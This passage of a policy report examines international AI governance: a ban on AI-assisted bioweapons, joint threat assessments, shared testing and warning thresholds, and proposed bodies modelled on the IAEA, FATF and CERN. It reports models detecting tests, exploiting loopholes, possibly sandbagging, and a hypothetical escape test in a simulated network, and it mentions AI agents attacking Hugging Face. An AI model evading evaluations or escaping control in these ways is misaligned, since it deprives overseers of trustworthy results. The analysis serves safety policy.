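That history is incomplete. Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and in 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The subway case is presumably the 1995 Tokyo attack, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon. Aum had also tried and failed to make an effective biological weapon, despite having money and trained scientists. Its failure suggests that making the weapon can be hard too, and AI might make it easier.

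Fear that a disease would spread back to their own people should restrain governments more than a group like Aum, which wanted mass death. Lewis's point about military use is therefore a good reason to expect states to accept a ban, but a weaker reason to think a ban is unnecessary. He also suggests asking how to supplement existing agreements such as the BWC, which could lead to the duties on companies and DNA suppliers.

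### When the fear of a weapon is enough

Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), worries more about governments. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, he argues that a country may seek a biological weapon because of what it believes about a rival, regardless of the rival's actual capabilities. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about one another and that suspicion in one field spreads to others.

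American politicians and company heads say that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity, and many of them also want to keep the most advanced AI from China. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States intends to dominate them, and become more suspicious of American biological research too. If they then started weapons research as a precaution, American officials would take it as confirmation of their own fears. Paxton offers no evidence that this has begun. But Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the United States when it said in 1969 that it was giving up biological weapons.

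A suspicious government would not believe a bare promise not to use AI to make biological weapons. The way countries carried out the ban could even increase suspicion. If American companies withheld biology tools from every Chinese scientist, Beijing might see the policy as another attempt to hold China back. Common rules on who may use the tools, and joint work on vaccines and disease detection, would be better evidence of peaceful intent.

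### Whether anyone could check

A ban on a use is harder to verify than a limit on training, because the forbidden activity may be a few conversations with a model. Anthropic judged its September cases on technical signs, such as whether the work involved pathogens that could cause a pandemic, together with the user's country, institution and efforts to hide their identity. In one case, which the company's classifiers did not block, Claude supplied information because the research was explicitly about attenuation (weakening a pathogen, often to make a vaccine).

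A state programme would be even harder to detect, since it could run an open-weight model on its own computers, and no company would have records of its use. Mistakes can also have serious consequences. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan after soil evidence seemed to link it to weapons. Lewis cites this as a biological weapons case, although American officials had alleged that the soil contained an ingredient of nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon.

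It would be much easier to check whether companies and suppliers took the required precautions. An auditor can ask for a model's test results, try to get past its safeguards and send a DNA manufacturer a suspicious order to see how it responds. These checks would show whether a country had put the agreed barriers in place, but they would not prove that no one was making a weapon. An agreement without laboratory inspections probably can't achieve more than this.

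Open-weight models limit those barriers. The best are only months behind closed models, so a safeguard that only closed models have may protect against a given capability for less than half a year. Tests before publication would help where governments enforced them, but one country that refused could supply everyone else with untested models. The extra months are still useful if governments use them to improve DNA screening and prepare for outbreaks, because those defences keep working after the model is public. RAND's plan also treats preparation as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain from a disease that doctors can quickly contain.

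### The cost to legitimate biology

On the day Amodei asked for the ban, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. He told the Council that it might lead to new gene therapies, though the finding was preliminary. The skills needed for such discoveries overlap with those a weapons designer would want, so a model that refuses all risky biology will also refuse many people trying to cure diseases.

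Guerra proposes tiers of access, under which anyone could use most biological data but only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse. Hospitals and drug companies could probably prove their credentials easily. Independent researchers and scientists at little-known universities in poorer countries would find it harder, and they also depend most on open tools. The BWC's Article X promises them access to biology for peaceful purposes, which has already caused disputes in Geneva. If companies alone decided who counted as legitimate, many governments would see the ban as a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves. An agreement would need common criteria for access and a way for rejected scientists to appeal.

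## Assessing AI threats jointly

Governments disagree about how dangerous AI models are, which makes every proposal so far harder to negotiate. In a joint threat assessment, governments work out together what AI systems can do, how likely those systems are to cause serious harm, and how soon. Two of Amodei's requests to the Security Council, for common testing standards and a way to verify what models can do, would help them do this.

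Assessing AI threats jointly has three parts. Scientists summarise existing research, testers examine particular models, and governments agree in advance which test results should lead to which actions. Governments have made the most progress on summaries and the least on deciding what would trigger action.

### Two summaries of the science

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a request by governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit for a shared account of the evidence. The first edition came out in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel that commented on drafts. China was among those countries, but the United States was not. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic also commented, but the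 writers had full discretion over the text.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that general-purpose systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. It also judged that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse, though this figure does not show how far an attacker would get with them. The report judged that models still lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were getting better at working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

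The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit and a more political origin. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve for three years as individuals, with no more than two of the same nationality. Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 of more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

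By the time the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States had turned against the panel. It forced a vote and lost 117 to two, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian nominee's links with a state-owned bank. Despite the American opposition, the panel includes two members from the United States, as well as two from China. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair it.

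The panel first met in March and finished its first report in about three months. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. On biology, the panel found that AI was gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms. It could not say by how much, or under what conditions this might lead to a deliberate pandemic.

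| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who writes it | A team under Bengio | 40 members whom the Assembly appoints |
| Who supports the work | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | UN staff, with money or help from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
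| What it covers | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | The opportunities, risks and effects of all AI, except military uses |
| What it has published | Full reports in 2025 and 2026 | A preliminary report in July 2026, with a full one due in 2027 |
| Whether it recommends policies | No | No, although its findings should be relevant to policy |

Both groups are fairly independent in formal terms, since no government can change their conclusions. But the *International AI Safety Report* depends on Britain for much of its staff. UN panel members must disclose conflicts of interest and promise not to take instructions from any government. However, the panel relies on voluntary donations, and the General Assembly may decide its future in the session that begins in September 2027.

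The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel are not fully independent of each other. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and at least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the report's 2026 edition. The panel also cites that edition for several of its main claims about risk. When the two agree, governments have somewhat stronger evidence than one expert assessment would provide, but weaker evidence than two independent assessments would.

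Bengio has also taken a public position on policy. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Bengio told ambassadors that the companies had chosen to race and could slow down. He is free to say so and may well be right, but a government that dislikes the panel's findings can use such remarks to question the panel's neutrality.

Excluding military AI leaves a more serious gap. The UN panel interprets its mandate to exclude biological and chemical misuse that concerns the military domain. It can therefore study a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon but not an army that does the same, although rival governments probably worry more about the army.

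### Testing models together

Summaries rely on published research, so they contain little about a model that a company finished last week. Governments need their own testers to assess such models, and ten governments coordinate theirs through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not among the members, which *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

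The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE Project's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed the new name and a narrower focus on the science of measurement in San Diego in December 2025. Britain now coordinates the work. The narrower focus may have helped keep the United States involved. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, says the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

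Members have run three joint exercises:

- **November 2024.** American, British and Singaporean testers all examined Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results.
- **February 2025.** Nine members tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages, as the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes. Safeguards were on average slightly weaker outside English.
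- **July 2025.** Members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The aim was to find better ways to test agents.

The United States is the only current member not listed among the participants in the last two exercises. All three exercises were mainly about methods, and governments did not learn from any of them whether a new frontier model was dangerous. But the work on methods was necessary, because two governments that get different scores for the same model cannot use either score in an agreement.

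In 2026 the network finished its first guidance for outside testers. Under this guidance, testers should define what they want to find out, record their settings so that others can compare results, and try hard to get the model's best performance. The last point matters most for safety because careless testing can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Membership does not give an institute access to unreleased models. Britain's institute has tested some from American companies under voluntary agreements, but the American government can also put pressure on the companies. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Other members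 may have to wait for a model's release or trust what the Americans tell them. The UN panel found that even governments with testers mostly see the data developers choose to share.

Common standards of the kind Amodei wants would partly solve this problem. Britain could accept the result of an American test without repeating it, much as aviation regulators rely on one another's certificates. China would be harder to include, but it has testers too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a set of safety tests from a Beijing institute and a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July. American and Chinese testers could start by running each other's tests on open-weight models, which would not reveal any company's secrets.

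### From a test result to an agreed action

A shared warning threshold is a test result that governments agree in advance to treat as a reason to act. The agreement has to specify both the result and the action. Developers now set their own thresholds, and the UN panel notes that nobody has standardised the tests or checks them from outside. In May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to develop proposals for shared thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025, but that summit ended without any.

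Suppose the United States and China agreed on a threshold for AI that can escape. Testers put a model in a sealed, simulated computer network and give it a day to copy itself to another machine and start running there. If it succeeds in at least 20% of attempts, its developer must keep it offline until safeguards improve, and the developer's government must tell the other government within three days. An American institute then tests an unreleased model, which escapes in eight of 50 attempts, or 16%.

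The developer says the model passed. Chinese officials reply that 50 attempts are too few, because the model could escape eight times by chance if its true escape rate were anywhere from about 8% to 29%. More testing can settle this dispute. If the institute ran 500 attempts and the model escaped in 80, the plausible range would shrink to between 13% and 19%, which is below the threshold.

An experiment cannot settle whether an agreement should count single attempts or sets of ten. A model that had actually got loose from its developer's control could try again after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, the model would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The same experiment therefore gives a result below 20% or far above it, depending on which the agreement counts.

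| Stage | What happens in the example | Where the governments could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | The model tries to escape a simulated network | Whether this predicts what it would do in a real one |
| Preparing the model | The institute gives it tools and instructions | How hard the testers should try to make it succeed |
| Reading the result | The model escapes in eight of 50 attempts | Whether the best estimate or the top of the range must stay below 20% |
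| Confirming it | China asks to repeat the test | Whether foreign testers may use an unreleased American model |
| Acting on it | The developer would have to keep the model offline | Whether its staff may still use it for research |
| Ending the restriction | The developer improves its safeguards | Whether safeguards are enough if the model can still escape without them |

The two governments can agree on these rules more easily before anyone has a result, because neither knows exactly which company will suffer. This advantage is limited because the United States can expect its companies to reach most thresholds first and will want them set high, while China has an incentive to want them set low for as long as it is behind.

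According to AISI's summary, France's institute advises testers with limited resources to establish, before running a test, which decision it will inform and what result would change that decision. Most published AI tests were instead designed to rank models or track progress, so a government that learned a model had scored 70% rather than 60% would still not know what to do.

### Secrecy, rivalry and speed

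Testers often cannot publish the results that matter most. A full account of how a model helped with a dangerous biology task could help an attacker do the same. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold sensitive biological and hacking data, as well as methods for bypassing safeguards.

Secrecy makes it harder for other governments to trust an evaluation's result. The White House has a framework for evaluating frontier AI but is not releasing it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). If other countries do not know what the Americans test for, they cannot tell how much a good result should reassure them. Governments could share the details confidentially, as allies do with intelligence, but rivals would be much less willing to do so.

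Test results also reveal how strong a country is. A government that reports that its model can break into a certain kind of network tells its rival what the model could do in a conflict. This, like the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, is a reason to report only whether a model has crossed a threshold, although even that would give the rival some information.

Even if all governments shared everything they knew, test results could still mislead them. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and the UN panel warns that a model could deliberately lower its score, whether or not a person told it to. A low score is therefore even weaker evidence of safety.

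Researchers are trying to detect deceptive models by examining their internal activity for signs of dishonesty. This is the most promising remedy, but outside testers would need deep access to a closed model to use it, so rival states would find it the hardest to accept.

Expert panels also work slowly compared with the pace of AI progress. By the end of July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was at least eight months old. At the recent rate of progress, models could by then complete tasks about four times as long as they could eight months earlier. The report's judgement on loss of control may still have been correct, but nobody could rely on it without checking again.

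The UN panel showed that 40 people from many countries can agree on a report within months. The annual schedule causes more of the delay than the writing does. The panel can also issue short briefs between reports. The subjects it has suggested so far include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control or biological weapons, which it could add at any time. A brief that combined recent test results from several institutes would be more useful to negotiators than a longer report a year later.

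### Whether shared science leads to agreement

When the panel published its report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). He assumed that governments will act on a danger they know about. Environmental treaties provide evidence for and against this assumption.

The protection of the ozone layer is the best example in favor of joint assessment. About 150 scientists completed a major international review of the ozone layer in 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol the following year. The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals damaging the layer. It also required expert assessments at least every four years and let the parties tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. After further evidence emerged in 1988, the parties agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs.

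Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, so agreement did not depend on a scientific consensus about every important question. It also helped that a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the United States, the largest producer, wanted a treaty.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had a harder task. Its first report in 1990 helped bring about the UN climate convention of 1992, and later reports informed the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to reject later. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Governments have mostly accepted the science but still disagree about who should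 pay to act on it.

AI resembles the ozone case in that only a few companies make the most capable models. But limiting AI would require sacrifices closer to those of limiting climate change, because nobody has a substitute that offers the benefits of frontier AI without its dangers. AI also has far more military value than CFCs or most uses of coal had. The United States pushed for the ozone treaty in 1987, but it has voted against the UN's AI panel.

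The clearest difference from the ozone assessments is that governments have no limit on AI to change in response to the UN panel's findings. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientists report to governments that already have a limit and a procedure for changing it. The UN panel presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days whose co-chairs write a summary.

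This suggests that governments should start negotiating before they have a complete assessment. They could begin with a modest agreement, such as a duty to report when a model crosses one threshold, and tighten it as the evidence improves. The channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed on for AI incidents could carry these reports, although a threshold is meant to give warning before an incident happens. Even this agreement would need someone to run the tests and settle disputed results, but the existing panels and institutes have no authority to do either for rival states.

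## Institutions proposed to run an agreement

Besides running tests and settling disputes, an organisation in charge of an AI agreement might have to set standards, inspect data centres, license developers, do research or share the benefits of AI. People who propose such an organisation usually have an existing one in mind:

| Power | Existing model | Who decides | Who pays | What a violator faces |
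|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards and review how countries apply them | Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering | About 40 members, by consensus | The members | A place on a public list, which makes banks wary |
| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A board of 35 countries, usually by majority | All members, with rich countries paying more | A report to the UN Security Council |
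| License | National aviation regulators, under common international standards | Each country's regulator | Taxpayers and the companies | Grounded aircraft, which other countries can also turn away |
| Do research jointly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Member countries, with one vote each | Members, according to national income | Loss of membership |
| Share benefits | The IAEA's help with medicine, farming and energy | The IAEA's board | Mostly voluntary donors | An end to the help |

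The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions for AI instead of a single one. Governments could then start with whichever power they find easiest to accept, but bodies with different members might apply different rules.

### The atomic agency model

In May 2023, OpenAI made the best-known proposal for an inspection agency. Its co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence projects would probably need "something like an IAEA" eventually. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. UN Secretary-General Guterres soon backed a similar agency, according to the Singapore research school RSIS (2023).

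Altman suggested an IAEA-like body again in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Xinhua reports that in September he asked the Security Council for common standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing warnings. These are more modest requests, which governments could meet without letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

That month Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, also cited the nuclear precedent. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Four days later The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, called on the United States and China to start negotiating common safety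 standards. The Elders say their goal is not to slow progress, so they want something less restrictive than a pause.

#### What the nuclear bargain exchanged

The Australian magazine Cosmos says the IAEA was built on a "grand bargain" that spread the benefits of nuclear technology along with controls on it. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the bargain more precise. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from countries that had it. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament but did not have to accept inspections.

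Copying this bargain directly would send inspectors to the wrong countries, because the most capable AI is in the United States and China. A limit on frontier development would have to start with inspections there. An agreement that let those two countries inspect everyone else might prevent new competitors, but it would not address the dangers that Bengio and Amodei described to the Security Council. Other countries would also remember that the nuclear powers still have their weapons more than 50 years after promising to negotiate disarmament.

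The leaders would also have less to offer than the nuclear powers did in 1970, when countries couldn't simply copy a reactor. Anyone can now download an open-weight model that is only months behind the best. Washington and Beijing might have to promise access to their newest models or a large supply of compute to persuade a country to give up developing its own frontier models.

Law and Ho discuss the IAEA's double mission of promoting and controlling nuclear technology. The two aims can conflict. For example, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI agency would run the same risk if it gave members model weights, because it could not take the weights back.

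#### How long safeguards took

The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War, as the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich writes in an essay for the German university RWTH Aachen. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its first inspection rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors, and it did not have rules for checking all of a country's nuclear material until 1971.

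Those rules focused on material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997, 44 years after Eisenhower's speech, the agency responded with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though countries can decline to sign it.

Negotiators on AI could copy much of this work, so they would not need 44 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent. Inspections began within weeks of its entry into force in 1997, but governments had signed it in 1993, after more than a decade of talks. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than 4,000-fold in the four years between signing and the first inspections. An AI agency would probably have to start work provisionally, before every country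 had ratified the treaty.

#### Chips, weights and fissile material

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on fissile material, meaning the plutonium and uranium that can fuel a bomb. An AI agency would have to deal with both chips and model weights, which behave very differently:

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Governments and closely regulated companies | Many companies, mostly private | Developers, and anyone at all once published |
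| How to get more | Run a reactor or an enrichment plant | Buy from a few manufacturers | Copy the file |
| What a theft leaves behind | A shortage | A shortage | The original, intact |
| Whether it reveals its purpose | Often: power-plant fuel is usually below 5% uranium-235, and weapons material is around 90% | No: the same chip can train models or serve customers | Only through tests, which can miss abilities |
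| How it ages | Stays usable for decades or longer | Becomes outdated within years | Never wears out, but newer models overtake it |

An agency could count chips, but for model weights it would have to rely on the developer's security, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. By contrast, stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so a shortfall of that size is cause for alarm. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over two hours.

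Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the nuclear comparison because the two fields are so different. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, also calls it the wrong analogy. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and verifiable tests, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. This argument is right about finished models but less persuasive about the largest training runs, which still need sites that satellites can see.

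Even an inspectorate that detected every violation could not punish violators by itself. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 and Iran in 2006. The Council later imposed sanctions on both, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. The United States and China could veto sanctions against themselves, so an AI agency could do little more than warn each about the other. Such a warning could still be valuable if it left enough time to respond.

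### Licences and insurance

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* compared frontier AI with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, where companies need permission before they act. Under Bengio's proposal, a developer would have to satisfy independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. The developer would also have to report every security incident and carry liability insurance. A licence gives a regulator more power than an inspection does, because the developer cannot start until the regulator agrees.

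Bengio did not say who would issue the licences. A single world agency would apply the same standard to everyone, but American and Chinese companies would have to show it their most valuable secrets, and it could stop either country's AI programme. In aviation, by contrast, national regulators certify aircraft, while an international organisation sets minimum standards and audits the regulators.

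An AI body could work in a similar way by certifying countries instead of companies. Members would refuse AI products, and perhaps goods made with AI, from a country whose regulator did not meet the standard. This would be a serious penalty for an exporter, but it would matter much less to a government that wanted a powerful model for its own army.

Insurance would give companies a financial reason to be careful. Suppose a developer's systems had a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, roughly the harm Amodei fears from a swarm of agents. An insurer would have to charge at least the expected loss of $2 billion a year, so halving the risk would save the developer about $1 billion a year. However, insurers have no reliable record from which to estimate the 1%, few could pay out $200 billion, and no payout could compensate anyone for a permanent loss of control. Nuclear law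 deals with losses too large to insure by capping what operators must insure, which leaves the public to bear the rest.

Licensing also depends on regulators who understand the technology and do not work for the industry. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators would also be tempted to rely on company employees, since most people who know how to test a frontier model work for a company that makes one. Bengio proposes scientific independence from the companies. In practice, this would require public salaries high enough to attract such people and limits on moving back to industry.

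### A joint laboratory

Alongside its proposed inspection agency, OpenAI suggested in 2023 that major governments could create a project that absorbed many existing efforts, or that there could be a collective limit on how much frontier capability grew each year. Gary Marcus had called in 2017 for a CERN for AI, a laboratory to do research that companies neglected. Andrea Miotti and two colleagues went much further in 2023, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and forbid everyone else to develop it.

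A laboratory that worked alongside companies would be easier to create than one with a monopoly. It could study how to control advanced systems and publish the results, and rivals could contribute without revealing their best models, but it would not slow anyone down. A laboratory with a monopoly would end the race among companies, provided that inspectors could find anyone who tried to compete with it.

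CERN is a poor guide to the second version. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to study questions with little immediate military or commercial value, and its convention requires it to publish its results, whereas a monopoly laboratory would have to keep its model weights secret. The laboratory's 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, which is more than CERN spends in a year, and buildings, electricity and staff would add to that.

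The most serious problem with a monopoly is that whoever controlled the laboratory would control the strongest AI in the world. Members could reduce the danger by requiring a large majority to approve each training run, and by splitting the cryptographic keys to the weights so that no country could use the weights alone. The host country could still send soldiers to seize the building. Dividing the laboratory between two countries would make a seizure less useful but give thieves a second site to attack.

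### Peer review with economic penalties

Wagman prefers the FATF as a model. Under the FATF, teams of experts from other countries review how well a government fights money laundering. Members meet three times a year and can put a country with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a blacklist. Banks then check transactions with that country more closely or avoid them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

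Wagman proposes that panels of public and private experts judge countries and companies on AI by outcomes, because technical rules would become obsolete within months. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, while others would face increasingly serious consequences. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but wants a wider group, such as the G20, to keep up the pressure.

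The FATF's record is mixed even in its own field. In *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit in Évian, the FATF says its reviews consistently find weaknesses in how countries apply its standards. Deciding by consensus also protects powerful members. The FATF suspended Russia in 2023 but did not blacklist it when Ukraine requested this in the following years. The Responsible AI Institute, which recommends the FATF as a model for the G7's work on AI, notes complaints that the FATF creates too many requirements. It also suggests copying the FATF's regional bodies, since the risks in Southeast Asia may differ from those in the United States.

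SCSP, an American think tank, proposes an institution that combines peer review with votes for companies. Only countries with a model above a set threshold, and the companies that make such models, would be full members. Governments together would have twice as many votes as companies, and each government's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it had. Violators would face consequences in the market.

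Under the voting rule, if five American companies, three Chinese and one French qualified for equal votes, the US government would have 37% of all votes and American companies another 19%. Voting together, they would have a majority and could rewrite the rules without anyone else's agreement. China would be very unlikely to join on those terms. Giving companies a vote on their own regulation also risks the regulatory capture that the other proposals try to prevent, although the companies' knowledge would be useful in an advisory role.

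### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than any other government in creating a new body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, warning of an AI "monopoly". According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, the plan included training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters.

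Twelve of WAICO's founders are Asian countries and ten are African, and the rest include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The United States is not a founding member. The organisation is outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony (Caixin Global, 2026). Any sovereign state can join (China Policy, *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, 2026).

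*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists broad purposes for WAICO: international cooperation, global governance and the healthy, orderly development of AI for everyone's benefit. It mentions no power to inspect data centres, license models or punish members, and it does not explain how members will vote or who will pay. Countries usually have to ratify such an agreement after signing it, so WAICO may not be fully operational for some time.

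For now WAICO looks mainly like a way to share benefits. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, highlights 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Sharing benefits responds to a real complaint, because most countries have little access to compute and little influence over the companies that control it. An Asian diplomat quoted by The Next Web said China presents itself as speaking for countries "being left behind in the AI race".

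WAICO could matter more for safety if its members gave it stronger powers, since China has the leading frontier developers outside the United States. It could begin by requiring members to test open-weight models before release. But China hosts the organisation and is by far its strongest AI power, so outsiders would have reason to doubt a finding that cleared a Chinese company.

### A global citizens' assembly

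All these bodies would leave the main decisions to governments, experts or companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes an assembly of ordinary people independent of all three. Landemore and Tang see the race as a stag hunt. They argue that restraint needs both verification and a witness whom every side believes, and that evaluators engaged by the companies could not be that witness.

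An earlier essay by Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes how people around the world could write common principles for AI in three steps:

1. AI companies use their models to ask a very large number of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months.
2. People discuss and revise the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating.
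3. Local and national assemblies take up the main questions, and a global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the text.

The UN would convene the final assembly. Companies would provide much of the money and technology at first, while governments would fund the later assemblies and commit to acting on the results. No court could enforce the principles. Landemore compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but would also deny countries and companies that refused to take part access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. Whoever controls those chips would have to agree to withhold them.

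Smaller trials suggest that the method is practical, although none required a great power to give up a military advantage. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) report that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, with climate as its first subject.

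Landemore acknowledges that AI models can distort what people tell them, because the models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in surveyed countries. Representation is also difficult. In an assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population, about 178 would come from India, 172 from China and 42 from the United States. The US government would probably object to those numbers, and Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government.

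An assembly would be badly suited to deciding whether a particular training run had broken a limit, because that decision requires technical evidence and must be made quickly. It could more usefully decide in advance what risks people should have to accept and what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether the officials had stayed within those bounds.

### A small club or every country

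A small club can act faster than a large one. Two governments can change a rule in a meeting, while almost 200 may spend years on it, as happened in the negotiations over biological weapons. A small club can also cover most of the frontier, because nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China. An agreement between those two countries would restrict more dangerous development than a treaty among all the others.

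Altman proposed a US-led club in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum of government representatives and independent experts that would set standards, assess risks and give those who followed the rules access to AI. American leadership might make the idea easier to accept in Washington, and access to frontier models would be a strong incentive for many countries. Unless China joined, the forum would cover only part of the frontier. Roehrlich observes that Eisenhower's proposal was partly a claim to leadership too. Beijing could easily see Altman's forum the same way.

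Universal membership has a stronger claim to legitimacy, because AI accidents and attacks can harm people in countries that have no frontier developers. A few may capture the benefits while many bear the risks, according to an essay from the National University of Singapore. Countries that help write the rules also have more reason to enforce them against smugglers, hidden data centres and companies looking for lenient jurisdictions. Their enforcement will matter more as capable models need fewer chips and more countries can train them.

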